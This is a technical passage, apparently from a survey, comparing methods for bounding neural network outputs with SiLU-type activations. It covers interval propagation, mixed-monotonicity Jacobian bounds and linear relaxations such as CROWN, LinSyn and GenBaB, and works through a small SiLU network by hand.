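Several methods bound the same matrix for other purposes, such as computing Lipschitz constants. RecurJac (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh) works backwards from the output. The sign of the output's derivative with respect to a hidden neuron determines which of that neuron's extreme slopes gives the worst case. When the sign is known, RecurJac fixes the slope at that value and multiplies it into the adjoining weight matrices, so the neuron no longer contributes an interval. Repeating this leaves a shallower network to bound, in which weights of opposite sign have already cancelled. The recursion takes at most $L$ times as long as Fast-Lip. As published, RecurJac requires slopes that are never negative, which excludes SiLU, GELU and Mish.

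Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, write the chain rule as a second computation attached to the network and carry linear bounds through both, instead of bounding the products by constants. Suppose a derivative $J \in [-1.5, 1.5]$ is multiplied by a ReLU slope between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the product by $-1.5$ and $1.5$. Shi and colleagues bound it by the lines $0.5J - 0.75$ and $0.5J + 0.75$, which are half as far apart and still depend on $J$, so later terms can cancel against them. They prove that no other pair of lines is tighter for this step and show that RecurJac is the special case of their method with constant bounds.

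On a three-layer network for handwritten digits, the average bound on the local Lipschitz constant was 3,257 from multiplying the norms of the layers, 1,091 from RecurJac and 688 from their method. Their method took 4.95 seconds, compared with 0.22 for RecurJac. Splitting cases for about another 47 seconds reduced its bound to 397.

For Proposition 2, the signs matter more than the norms, and the same paper reports an experiment on signs. The network predicted whether a person has a high income, and Shi and colleagues varied one feature at a time over its full range in the data. They could prove that the prediction rises with age for 40% of the test cases, compared with 32% for RecurJac. For years of education the shares were 58% and 55%, and for weekly working hours 98% and 95%. The error term would vanish in every case with such a proof. The gains are modest, but the networks were small,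 and Shi and colleagues expect larger gains for larger models.

Newer work comes from control engineering. A neural control barrier function is a network whose output marks which states of a machine are safe, and verifying it requires bounds on its gradient. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) developed such bounds for ReLU networks. *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to smooth activations under the name LightCROWN.

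LightCROWN computes the exact smallest and largest slope of each neuron on its pre-activation interval by checking the endpoints and every turning point of $\varphi'$ inside. It then multiplies slopes and weights in interval arithmetic, starting from the output. For SiLU, the first step gives the same bounds as Meyer's local-bound rule, so the method is close to the interval chain rule run in the opposite direction. The paper compares LightCROWN with linear relaxations of the activations. For adversarially trained barrier functions of a simulated quadrotor, with no extra safety margin, LightCROWN verified 92.8% of the regions in 903 seconds, while the CROWN baseline verified 37.5% in 1,503 seconds.

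LightCROWN did not do better in every case. For an ordinarily trained model of a car with a safety margin of 0.1, it verified 47.9% of the regions, while the baseline verified 50.5%. Either LightCROWN's bounds are sometimes looser on the same region, or the two programs differ in some other respect. The bounds could be looser even though the slope bounds are exact for each neuron alone, because adding them up treats the neurons as independent, whereas linear bounds can preserve part of the dependence.

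Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on tanh networks with one hidden layer and cover Swish only in the text. Their printed recursion is not valid for deeper SiLU networks. To bound a product from below, it multiplies the lower bound on the slope by the lower bound on the derivative whenever the latter is positive. With a slope in $[-0.1, 0.9]$ and a derivative in $[1, 2]$, this gives $-0.1$, but the product can be as low as $-0.2$. The error does not arise with one hidden layer, because the derivative at this step is then a known weight rather than an interval. The four-product rule for intervals fixes the error in general.

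Other work relaxes the derivative itself with sloping lines. Examples are *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* and *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), which relaxes the derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid. Existing software could already bound tanh's derivative, $1 - \tanh^2 x$, by combining relaxations of tanh and the square, but the latter paper derives a relaxation of the derivative as a single function. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, present the verifier $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN as an engine that bounds any nonlinear function written as a graph of supported operations. A Jacobian written out by the chain rule is such a function.

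### Using tighter Jacobian bounds in Proposition 2

Proposition 2 holds for any valid entry-by-entry bounds on the Jacobian, and using tighter bounds than the interval chain rule gives can improve the result greatly. In the five-layer example, a method that used the equality of the two neurons in each layer would bound the derivative at layer 5 by $[0.010, 0.217]$ instead of $[-0.328, 0.624]$. The derivative would then be known to be positive, so two evaluations would give the exact output range, $[0.198, 0.255]$. The methods above could supply such bounds for the corner rule, but the papers that present them use them instead for Lipschitz constants, monotonicity proofs and control conditions.

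The earlier examples show two requirements for the combination. First, the bounds must hold over the whole input box of the partial network. Bounds computed from the original input box are valid for every $NN(1,l)$, but using them for a partial network that starts later would repeat the error in the printed algorithm. Second, narrower Jacobian bounds can change which corner is chosen and loosen the result, so the new interval should be intersected with the one from the old bounds to prevent any loss.

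The error term remains wherever a derivative actually changes sign, even with exact Jacobian bounds. The slope bounds for the single SiLU neuron on $[-3, 1]$ were exact, and its interval was still two thirds too wide. Tighter Jacobian bounds also take more computation. Methods that produce them through linear relaxations must relax the network's activations, and those relaxations can bound the output directly, without corner evaluations.

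## Linear relaxations of SiLU and other non-monotone activations

A linear relaxation encloses an activation function between two straight lines over a given pre-activation interval. For a neuron with pre-activation $z \in [l, u]$, the lines satisfy

$$\underline{\alpha}z + \underline{\beta} \ \le\ \varphi(z)\ \le\ \overline{\alpha}z + \overline{\beta} \qquad\text{for every } z \in [l, u].$$

An interval bound gives only the lowest and highest output of the neuron, while the two lines also show roughly how the output changes with $z$. Propagating the lines through the layers gives two linear functions of the network's inputs, one above the output and one below it. The largest and smallest values of these functions over the input box follow from the signs of their coefficients, as in interval bound propagation.

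### Forwards or backwards

Forward methods store a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, both linear functions of the network's inputs, and update them layer by layer. ReluVal, which Wang and colleagues used in their aircraft example, does this for ReLU networks, but it often has to replace a linear bound with a constant when a pre-activation can have either sign. Its successor, Neurify, bounds the ReLU between two lines in that case. VeriNet stores one linear function per neuron and a separate error term for each relaxed neuron that feeds into it.

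CROWN, published in 2018, works backwards. It starts from the quantity it has to bound, written as $a^\top h + c$ in terms of the last hidden layer's outputs $h_i = \varphi(z_i)$. For an upper bound it replaces $h_i$ with its upper line where $a_i$ is positive and with its lower line where $a_i$ is negative:

$$a^\top h + c \ \le\ \sum_{a_i > 0} a_i\big(\overline{\alpha}_i z_i + \overline{\beta}_i\big) + \sum_{a_i < 0} a_i\big(\underline{\alpha}_i z_i + \underline{\beta}_i\big) + c.$$

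Each $z_i$ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Substituting these sums gives a bound of the same form one layer earlier, and the procedure repeats until only the network's inputs remain. Kern and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, a linear-programming solver using the same two lines per neuron would get the same bound, but much more slowly.

A backward method can give tighter bounds because it adds up a neuron's contributions along different paths before choosing a line for that neuron. Suppose a SiLU neuron has output $h$, two ReLU neurons each take $h + 1$ as input, and the network outputs their difference. Since $h + 1$ is always positive, both ReLU neurons pass it on unchanged and the output is zero. In the backward calculation, the coefficient of $h$ is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the lines for SiLU drop out and the bound is exact. A forward method that keeps a lower and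 an upper function for each neuron subtracts the lower function of one ReLU neuron from the upper function of the other, so the gap between SiLU's lines remains in the bound. VeriNet's separate error terms avoid this particular loss.

CROWN takes more computation than a forward method because it needs the pre-activation interval of every neuron before it can construct its linear bounds. Each layer's intervals require a separate backward pass, so the work grows with $L^2$, where $L$ is the number of layers. For $L = 10$ layers of $n = 100$ neurons and 100 inputs, these passes take about $L(L-1)n^3$, or 90 million, multiplications. A forward method with two functions per neuron takes about 18 million, and far fewer if the network has few inputs. Meyer's algorithm, by the earlier count, takes about 420 million on the same network.

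### Drawing the lines for SiLU

SiLU is convex between $-2.3994$ and $2.3994$ and concave on either side. Where a curve is convex, the chord between its two end points lies above it and every tangent lies below it. On $[-1, 1]$ the chord is $0.5x + 0.231$ and the tangent at zero is $0.5x$, so

$$0.5x \ \le\ \varphi(x)\ \le\ 0.5x + 0.231.$$

Other tangents are also valid. Most verifiers choose the lines that enclose the smallest area. The area under a line is the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint, so the best lower line is the valid line that is highest at the midpoint. If the whole interval lies in the convex part, this line is the tangent at the midpoint.

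When the interval crosses one of the inflection points, this tangent may cut through the curve. On $[-1.5, 5.5]$ the midpoint is 2, and the tangent there reaches 5.579 at the right end, where SiLU is only 5.478. The best valid line instead passes through the right end of the curve and touches it at a point $t$ in the convex part, which has to satisfy

$$\varphi(t) + (5.5 - t)\,\varphi'(t) = \varphi(5.5).$$

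This equation has no simple closed-form solution, but bisection solves it. The tangent at 0 passes below the right end of the curve and the tangent at 2.3994 passes above it, so $t$ lies in between. The tangent at 1.2 passes below, the one at 1.8 above and the one at 1.5 below, and further halving gives $t \approx 1.661$. The lower line is then about $1.063x - 0.370$. The upper line is the chord, about $0.822x + 0.959$.

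Bisection gives a small bracket around $t$, not its exact value. To keep the bound sound, the program can use the end of the bracket whose tangent passes below the right end of the curve. This tangent is below SiLU throughout the convex part. On the concave part, SiLU minus the tangent is concave and non-negative at both ends, so it is non-negative everywhere between them.

The chord can also fail as an upper line. On $[-4, -2]$, SiLU is $-0.142$ at $x = -3$, above the chord's $-0.155$. Most of this interval lies in the concave part, and here the chord is the lower line and the tangent at $-3$ is the upper one. If an interval contains both inflection points, the chord is always a valid upper line. Wilhelm and colleagues infer this from SiLU falling and then rising, which isn't sufficient for functions in general, but comparing slopes confirms it for SiLU. The chord's slope lies between 0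 and 1, while SiLU's slope is negative at the left end and greater than 1 at the right end. The curve therefore drops below the chord at the left end and rises back to it at the right end without crossing it.

### Choosing the slope for the output

The lines that enclose the smallest area do not always give the tightest bound on the network's output. For the SiLU neuron on $[-3, 1]$, the upper line is the chord $0.218x + 0.513$. Bisection shows that the tangent at any point from $-2.148$ to $1$ is a valid lower line, and the midpoint rule gives the tangent at $-1$, which is $0.072x - 0.197$. Over this interval, the two lines give $[-0.414, 0.731]$, which is tighter than Meyer's $[-0.542, 1.130]$ but looser than the exact range, $[-0.278, 0.731]$. Using the horizontal tangent at SiLU's minimum as the lower line encloses slightly more area but makes the lower bound exact.

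A horizontal line is not always the best choice either. When a network subtracts the outputs of two identical SiLU neurons on $[-3, 1]$, the true difference is zero, but interval propagation gives $\pm 1.010$. The lines with the smallest area between them give $\pm 0.855$. A lower line parallel to the chord, $0.218x - 0.082$, cancels the terms in $x$ and gives $\pm 0.594$, the tightest bound any two lines can give here.

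α-CROWN (2021) searches for good slopes automatically. Since every permitted slope gives a sound bound, it can treat the slopes of all neurons as adjustable parameters and improve them by gradient descent on the output bound. A user can stop the search at any time and keep a valid result. However, each step repeats the backward calculation. In a test by Kern and colleagues on a SiLU digit classifier, the initial bounds for 100 images took α-CROWN 9.8 seconds, and 20 steps for each side of the bounds took the total to 3,959 seconds.

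### From hand-made lines to automatic ones

The published version of Meyer's paper (2022) described VeriNet and CROWN as unable to handle SiLU. CROWN's substitution step works for any activation with lower and upper bounding lines, but an expert had to derive those lines for each activation. Also in 2022, Paulsen and Wang found hand-made rules only for common functions such as ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh and the exponential, and for some two-input functions in recurrent networks.

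One tool could already get around this. auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that extends CROWN to general computation graphs, also has rules for arithmetic operations, so it can bound SiLU as the product of $x$ and the sigmoid of $x$. On $[-1.5, 5.5]$, Paulsen and Wang report that it produced roughly

$$-0.15x - 0.495 \ \le\ \varphi(x)\ \le\ 0.825x + 0.96.$$

The upper line nearly matches the chord found above, but the lower line slopes downwards while SiLU rises to 5.478. The area between the two lines is about 23.8, compared with 5.9 for the pair found by bisection. The extra area comes from treating the two factors as independent when both depend on the same input.

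LinSyn bounds the activation as a whole and needs only its formula. It samples the function at evenly spaced points and uses linear programming to find the line above all the samples with the smallest area under it. The curve may rise above this line between samples, so a local optimiser estimates the largest violation and LinSyn shifts the line up by slightly more than that. dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, then checks the line over the whole interval. If the check fails, LinSyn raises the line by another $10^{-6}$ and tries again. It finds the lower line the same way, and computing both usually takes less than a hundredth of a second.

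Paulsen and Wang tested LinSyn on convolutional networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with 2,608 and 5,376 neurons. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255 for digits and 1/255 for photographs. On the SiLU networks, LinSyn proved robustness for 76% of the correctly classified digits and 35% of the photographs, compared with 34% and 3% for auto_LiRPA's decomposition. On the GELU networks, the shares were 72% and 31%, compared with 1% and 0%. The extra solver calls made the SiLU digit test take 796 seconds instead of 15.

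Wilhelm and colleagues derived the envelopes of SiLU and GELU, which are their tightest convex and concave bounds. When the interval contains both inflection points, the lower envelope of SiLU has three parts: a straight line from the left end to a tangent point, SiLU itself, and a straight line from a second tangent point to the right end. A linear relaxation can use any lower line that lies on or below this envelope, and no others. Computing the envelope for SiLU took 1.41 microseconds, more than seven times as long as bounding SiLU through its formula, because the program has to solve for the tangent points.

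The extra time was worthwhile in their application, finding the global minimum of a network's output. On 100 random SiLU networks, their solver finished 91 problems within 15 minutes using the envelopes, compared with 78 using the formula-based bounds. The shifted geometric mean of the solution time fell from 36.77 to 5.04 seconds. These networks had untrained weights and at most four hidden layers of five neurons, so the experiment provides little evidence about classifiers of the size that LinSyn handled.

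### Splitting at the neuron

Even with tight lines, a verifier can fail, and the problem is then usually split into cases. Splitting the input box is impractical for images, as noted earlier, so branch-and-bound verifiers split the pre-activation interval of a single neuron and draw new lines on each part. The obvious place to split a ReLU neuron is zero, because ReLU is exactly linear on each side, but a smooth activation has no point that leaves both parts linear.

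GenBaB, the framework from *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, splits each interval at the point that minimises the total area between the new lines. It precomputes these points for a grid of intervals and stores them in a table. For the SiLU neuron on $[-3, 1]$, the smallest possible area between the lines is 2.25. Splitting at the midpoint, $-1$, reduces this to 0.53, and splitting near $-0.6$ reduces it to 0.43. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates the improvement for each candidate using linear bounds saved from the first pass, which avoids a full recalculation for each one.

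The authors also gave CROWN and its optimised version a dedicated relaxation for GELU. They tested adversarially trained GELU networks with four layers of 100, 200 or 500 neurons on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per image. For each network, they kept 100 images that plain CROWN could not verify and an attack could not break. The next table lists how many of these images each version verified.

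| Version | 4 × 100 | 4 × 200 | 4 × 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised slopes, no splitting | 44 | 33 | 27 |
| Older neuron choice, split at the midpoint | 64 | 54 | 39 |
| GenBaB's neuron choice, split at the midpoint | 74 | 59 | 36 |
| GenBaB's neuron choice and split points | 82 | 65 | 39 |

Splitting nearly doubles the number of verified images for the two smaller networks but helps less for the largest, where GenBaB's refinements verify no more images than the older rules. Computing the split points takes little time, since the table for GELU took 82 seconds and is reused for every image. The experiments did not include SiLU or Mish, although the method would apply to both.

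### Lines by shifting

The generic relaxation of Kern and colleagues, published in June 2026, makes optimised slopes available for almost any activation. It fixes a slope $m$ first and then computes how far up the line $mx$ has to move to clear the curve:

$$b(m) = \max_{x \in [l, u]} \big(\varphi(x) - mx\big).$$

The line $mx + b(m)$ is valid for every $m$, so gradient descent can change the slope without making the bound unsound. The maximum lies at an end of the interval or at a point where $\varphi'(x) = m$. For the sigmoid, tanh and ELU, a formula gives the points where $\varphi'(x) = m$.

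SiLU, GELU and Mish have no such formula, and running a verified search for every neuron at every step would take too long. Before the descent starts, the program therefore builds one piecewise linear function above the activation and another below it, and uses a Lipschitz constant to prove that they enclose the curve. Each later step only has to compare the endpoints of a few line segments.

Some slopes are not worth trying. If an upper line is steeper than every edge of the curve's upper convex hull, some less steep line is lower almost everywhere on the interval. On $[-3, 1]$, excluding such slopes leaves only the chord's slope, 0.218, for SiLU's upper line, and the range from $-0.097$ to $0.928$ for its lower line. Without this restriction, the descent could jump to much worse bounds after a single step.

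Kern and colleagues tested the method on networks of the same kind and size as LinSyn's, with the same pixel changes. The table gives the number of images verified out of 100, counting misclassified images as failures. The example-guided method is a follow-up by Paulsen and Wang that prepares its lines in advance. The last row gives the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample, and no sound method can verify more images than that.

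| Method | SiLU, MNIST | GELU, MNIST | Mish, MNIST | SiLU, CIFAR-10 | GELU, CIFAR-10 | Mish, CIFAR-10 | Seconds for SiLU, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN, initial lines | 34 | 64 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 9.8 |
| α-CROWN, optimised | 47 | 70 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 1 | 3,959 |
| LinSyn | 76 | 72 | – | 23 | 20 | – | 1,338 |
| Example-guided | 74 | 70 | 28 | 23 | 19 | 19 | 115 |
| Shifting, initial lines | 76 | 72 | 63 | 23 | 20 | 19 | 567 |
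| Shifting, optimised | 76 | 75 | 66 | 23 | 21 | 20 | 5,860 |
| No attack succeeded | 86 | 92 | 92 | 61 | 60 | 60 | |

For SiLU, the large gain comes from treating the function as a whole. Every method that does so verifies between 74 and 76 digits, and optimising the slopes afterwards takes ten times as long without verifying any more. Optimisation helps α-CROWN, but not enough to make up for a poor starting relaxation. The claim that shifting verifies up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods matches the result for LiSHT on MNIST, where shifting verified 86 digits and the example-guided method verified 11. For SiLU, shifting's only gain over LinSyn is a shorter time when the initial lines are enough.

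The drawbacks of decomposition are clearest for Mish, which α-CROWN breaks into many elementary operations. Each operation loosens the bound and makes the network effectively deeper. α-CROWN verified 6 digits in 16,172 seconds, while the optimised shifting method verified 66 in 6,213 seconds.

### Current tool support

Between the 2022 and 2026 tests, the standard tools improved on GELU but apparently not on SiLU. On GELU digit networks, auto_LiRPA verified 1% of images in LinSyn's 2022 tests, while α-CROWN's initial lines verified 64 of 100 in 2026, after a dedicated GELU relaxation had replaced the decomposition. For SiLU the figure was 34% both times, and the CIFAR-10 results also agree once misclassified images are taken into account. This suggests that the version of auto_LiRPA that Kern and colleagues tested still had no dedicated lines for SiLU. They built their own method into auto_LiRPA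 and released the code, so tight SiLU bounds are available, though not from the default relaxation in that comparison.

Results from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, are a poor guide to how tightly a verifier bounds SiLU. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which builds on α-CROWN, won every edition from 2021 to 2025. Some benchmarks go beyond ReLU, including one from 2023 on electric power grids that combines a network with sines, sigmoids, products and squares. GenBaB verified 22 of its 23 instances, and an attack found a counterexample for the other. But a tool can handle all of these functions well and still bound SiLU loosely.

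### What a new activation requires

Meyer presented mixed monotonicity as more general than linear relaxations and easier to extend. The next table compares what a user must now supply to add an activation to each method.

| Method | What the user supplies | Bounds for SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired interval rule | The function and its turning points | Exact for one neuron |
| Meyer's bound | The function, its derivative and the derivative's two extreme points | Exact where the slope keeps its sign, otherwise widened |
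| Hand-made relaxation | Valid lines for every kind of interval | Tight if well designed |
| Decomposition in auto_LiRPA | The formula, in supported operations | Loose |
| LinSyn | The formula | Tight, but slow to compute |
| Shifting | The formula, and a Lipschitz constant or the points with a given slope | Tight, with adjustable slopes |

The claim that mixed-monotonicity bounds are more general than linear relaxations no longer holds. LinSyn accepts any formula that dReal can evaluate, including functions of several inputs, and the shifting method accepts sine and functions with jumps, neither of which fits Meyer's local-bound rule. Linear relaxations also cover more kinds of network. α,β-CROWN has rules for products and quotients, so it can bound vision transformers. In GenBaB's tests on a vision transformer with one layer and three attention heads, it verified 49 of the 67 images on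 which attacks had failed. The same rules apply to the product in a SwiGLU block, which Meyer's algorithm does not cover.

The claim about ease of use is better supported, but only in comparison with hand-made relaxations. Shifting can work from the same information as Meyer's rule, but it also needs a verified search to build the enclosing functions and gradient descent to pick the starting slopes. Meyer's rule evaluates the derivative at no more than four points per neuron, and its results don't depend on a solver tolerance or learning rate. This is still an advantage for someone writing a small verifier from scratch.

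## One small SiLU network bounded by all three methods

A network with two SiLU neurons is small enough to bound by hand with each method, and it already produces two different rankings. It takes one number $x$ and computes

$$h_1 = \varphi(x+1), \qquad h_2 = \varphi(x), \qquad z = h_1 - \tfrac12 h_2.$$

The output neuron has no activation, which Meyer's method allows because each layer may use a different activation. The figures below come from direct calculation rather than a published experiment, and most are given to three decimals.

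### Inputs between 0 and 1

Interval propagation bounds $h_1$ by $[\varphi(1), \varphi(2)] = [0.731, 1.762]$ and $h_2$ by $[0, 0.731]$. Both ranges are exact. Combining them gives

$$z \in [0.731 - 0.366,\ 1.762 - 0] = [0.366, 1.762].$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $h_1$ increases by 1.031 and half of $h_2$ increases by 0.366, so $z$ increases by the difference, 0.665. Interval propagation adds the two increases and returns a width of 1.396. It would be exact if the output neuron added half of $h_2$ instead of subtracting it.

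For the mixed-monotonicity bound, the slope of $h_1$ lies in $[0.928, 1.091]$ and the slope of $h_2$ in $[0.5, 0.928]$. The derivative of the output therefore satisfies

$$0.464 = 0.928 - \tfrac12\cdot 0.928 \ \le\ \frac{dz}{dx}\ \le\ 1.091 - \tfrac12\cdot 0.5 = 0.841.$$

The derivative is positive on the whole interval, so the error term is zero and evaluating the network at the two endpoints gives the exact range, $[0.731, 1.396]$. The derivative bounds are loose, since the true derivative stays between 0.627 and 0.682.

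For the linear relaxation, SiLU is convex on both pre-activation intervals. The upper lines are then chords, and the usual lower lines are the tangents at the midpoints:

$$1.041x + 0.706 \le h_1 \le 1.031x + 0.731, \qquad 0.740x - 0.059 \le h_2 \le 0.731x.$$

The lower bound on $z$ uses the lower line of $h_1$ and the upper line of $h_2$, and the upper bound uses the other two:

$$0.676x + 0.706 \ \le\ z\ \le\ 0.661x + 0.760.$$

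Over the interval this gives $[0.706, 1.421]$, which is about 8% too wide. The terms in $x$ partly cancel, and the remaining excess width comes from the choice of tangent. The relaxation is also exact if it uses the tangent to $h_1$ at $x = 0$ and the tangent to $h_2$ at $x = 1$.

### Inputs between −3 and 1

On the wider interval, $z$ falls from $-0.167$ at $x = -3$ to a minimum of $-0.179$ near $x = -2.556$, then rises to 1.396 at $x = 1$. SiLU's own minimum lies inside both pre-activation intervals, $[-2, 2]$ and $[-3, 1]$. The repaired interval rule gives $h_1 \in [-0.278, 1.762]$ and $h_2 \in [-0.278, 0.731]$, which give $z \in [-0.644, 1.901]$.

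The slope of $h_1$ now lies in $[-0.091, 1.091]$ and the slope of $h_2$ in $[-0.100, 0.928]$, so

$$-0.555 \le \frac{dz}{dx} \le 1.141.$$

The centre is positive and the rising rule applies. The error term is $0.5546 \cdot 4 \approx 2.218$, and applying Proposition 2 once to the whole network gives

$$[-0.167 - 2.218,\ 1.396 + 2.218] \approx [-2.386, 3.615].$$

This interval is almost four times as wide as the true range. Applying the proposition layer by layer gives a tighter interval. It bounds $h_1$ by $[-0.602, 2.125]$ and $h_2$ by $[-0.542, 1.130]$, which is the single-neuron bound from before. The output layer is linear and adds no error term, so $z \in [-1.167, 2.396]$. Algorithm 1 intersects this interval with the whole-network interval and returns it unchanged, since it lies inside. The layer-by-layer interval is still wider than the interval-propagation bound because its ranges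 for the hidden neurons are wider.

The midpoint tangents and chords are now

$$0.5x + 0.5 \le h_1 \le 0.5x + 1.262, \qquad 0.072x - 0.197 \le h_2 \le 0.218x + 0.513,$$

which give $z \in [-0.929, 1.824]$. Surprisingly, this is also wider than the interval-propagation bound. The lower line for $h_1$ drops to $-1$ at $x = -3$, although $h_1$ never goes below $-0.278$.

Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, studied the same reversal in ReLU networks trained with interval bounds, where CROWN's bounds are often very loose. They point out that interval propagation is itself a linear relaxation that uses only horizontal lines. CROWN's bounds can therefore be looser only if its lines are worse, and they prove that a suitable choice of lines always makes CROWN the tighter method. The proof assumes an increasing activation, which excludes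 SiLU, but better lines help here as well. If the lower line for $h_1$ has slope 0.109, half the slope of the chord above $h_2$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the lower bound rises to $-0.309$. Using the tangent to $h_2$ at $x = 1$ makes the upper bound exact. No other lines give a tighter result, and α-CROWN is designed to find such lines automatically by searching over slopes.

The last column of the table gives the width after splitting $[-3, 1]$ at its midpoint, bounding each half and taking the union.

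| Method | Bounds for $x \in [0, 1]$ | Width | Bounds for $x \in [-3, 1]$ | Width | Width after one split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True range | $[0.731, 1.396]$ | 0.665 | $[-0.179, 1.396]$ | 1.575 | 1.575 |
| Repaired interval propagation | $[0.366, 1.762]$ | 1.396 | $[-0.644, 1.901]$ | 2.545 | 2.262 |
| Mixed monotonicity, whole network | $[0.731, 1.396]$ | 0.665 | $[-2.386, 3.615]$ | 6.000 | 1.817 |
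| Mixed monotonicity, layer by layer | $[0.366, 1.762]$ | 1.396 | $[-1.167, 2.396]$ | 3.562 | 2.317 |
| Linear relaxation, midpoint tangents | $[0.706, 1.421]$ | 0.715 | $[-0.929, 1.824]$ | 2.753 | 1.782 |
| Linear relaxation, best tangents | $[0.731, 1.396]$ | 0.665 | $[-0.309, 1.396]$ | 1.705 | 1.583 |

### The derivative's lower bound decides

On $[-3, 1]$, the corner values differ by 1.563 and the error term enters twice, so if the lower bound on the derivative is $-d$, the whole-network interval has width $1.563 + 8d$. This is narrower than the interval from interval propagation only if $d$ is below about 0.123. The interval chain rule gives $d = 0.555$, which makes the whole-network interval wider.

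The true derivative never goes below $-0.047$, so almost all of this is dependency loss. The chain rule combines the lowest slope of $h_1$, at $x = -3$, with the highest slope of $h_2$, at $x = 1$. With exact derivative bounds, Proposition 2 would give $[-0.354, 1.583]$, which is narrower than the bounds from interval propagation and the midpoint tangents. Loose derivative bounds don't widen the output bounds if they still establish the derivative's sign, but otherwise the error term multiplies the looseness by the width of the input interval.

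Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, report the same split on a function with two outputs, for inputs between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The output $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ increases in both inputs. A bound built from a corner value and derivative bounds gives its exact range, $[-0.18, 0.22]$, while plain interval arithmetic gives the wider $[-0.22, 0.22]$. For the output $(x_1 + x_2)^2$, whose derivatives change sign, interval arithmetic is exact and all four derivative-based bounds they tried are at least three times too wide. They conclude that most of these methods have no general ranking.

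Two of those four bounds start from the midpoint of the box instead of a corner. For the SiLU network on $[-3, 1]$, the output at the midpoint is 0.134 and can change by at most $1.141 \cdot 2$ on either side, which gives $[-2.147, 2.416]$. This is narrower than the whole-network corner bound, which uses the same derivative bounds. On $[0, 1]$, the midpoint bound has width 0.841 and is wider than the corner bound, which is exact.

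### Splitting the input interval

Splitting $[-3, 1]$ at $-1$ changes the ranking again. On the right half, $[-1, 1]$, the derivative of $z$ lies in $[0.036, 1.055]$, so $z$ is increasing and the mixed-monotonicity bound $[0.134, 1.396]$ is exact. On the left half, $[-3, -1]$, the derivative bounds are $[-0.127, 0.550]$ and the error term is 0.254, which gives $[-0.421, 0.388]$. The union of the two output intervals is $[-0.421, 1.396]$.

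One split reduces the width from 6.000 to 1.817. The remaining error term is about a ninth of the old one, because the piece is half as wide and the derivative's lower bound is less than a quarter of its former size. The midpoint happens to be a good place to split, because the chain rule could not establish the derivative's sign on the right-hand piece if that piece started further left than about $-1.07$.

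With one, two, four and eight equal pieces, the excess width is 4.425, 0.242, 0.035 and 0.004 for the whole-network bound, and 0.970, 0.687, 0.394 and 0.233 for interval propagation. These results agree with the general rates that Jafarpour and colleagues quote from the interval-analysis literature. The excess shrinks in proportion to the width of the pieces for plain interval arithmetic, and in proportion to the square of that width for derivative-based bounds. Wang and colleagues prove the slower rate for ReLU networks, where $N$ equal pieces leave an excess of at most a constant divided by $N$.

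The square comes from the error term, which is a derivative bound times a width. If the derivative of a smooth function such as SiLU changes sign inside a short piece, it is close to zero throughout that piece, so both factors shrink. At ReLU's kink, only the width shrinks, because the slope bounds stay at $[0, 1]$ however short the piece is. *Tight Remainder-Form Decomposition Functions with Applications to Constrained Reachability* (Khajenejad and Yong, 2021) includes functions with kinks in its theory, so it guarantees only the slower rate for its decomposition functions.

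With several inputs, a program also has to choose which one to split. Wang and colleagues multiply the bound on each input's derivative by the width of its range and bisect the input with the largest product. If a derivative keeps its sign, their program replaces the input's range with its two endpoints and never splits it. Newer verifiers still split inputs. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) splits the input set whenever its bounds are inconclusive and its search for a counterexample fails, then refines each part before bounding it again.

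### Intersecting the bounds

As in Algorithm 1, the overlap of two sound intervals is itself sound, even when the intervals come from different methods. The overlap runs from the larger of the two lower bounds to the smaller of the two upper bounds. Khajenejad and Yong prove a version for decomposition functions, in which the combined bounds remain increasing in one argument and decreasing in the other. They recommend using their bound alongside existing ones because they found no method that was consistently the tightest.

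On $[-3, 1]$, interval propagation gives the better lower bound, $-0.644$, and the midpoint tangents give the better upper bound, $1.824$. The intersection of these two intervals has width 2.468, which is narrower than either. Adding the mixed-monotonicity interval doesn't tighten it further, because that interval contains both of the others.

After the split, interval propagation gives $[-0.207, 0.139]$ on the left half, where the derivative's sign is uncertain. This is close to the true $[-0.179, 0.134]$ and much tighter than the mixed-monotonicity bound. On the right half, the mixed-monotonicity bound is exact, while interval propagation gives $[-0.366, 1.896]$. Keeping the better bound on each half gives $[-0.207, 1.396]$ overall, with width 1.603, compared with 1.575 for the true range. With the same split, mixed monotonicity alone gives a width of 1.817 and interval propagation alone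 gives 2.262.

The program must intersect the methods' bounds within each half before taking the union of the two halves. If it first takes the union for each method and then intersects, it gets $[-0.366, 1.396]$, with width 1.762, because the union replaces interval propagation's good lower bound on the left half with its poor one on the right.

Intersecting the bounds takes one comparison per bound, so nearly all the extra computation comes from running the second method. By the earlier counts for ten layers of 100 neurons, a separate run of interval propagation would add about 0.05% to the multiplications in Meyer's algorithm, while CROWN would add about 20%.

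An independent check of the result has to repeat both calculations. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks and their bounds in the proof assistant Lean, accepts a claimed bound that is looser than the one its checker recomputes, but rejects a tighter one unless the checker can prove it. A checker that recomputed only the interval bounds would therefore reject the upper bound of 1.824 on $[-3, 1]$, even though that bound is correct.

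## Measured tightness and running time

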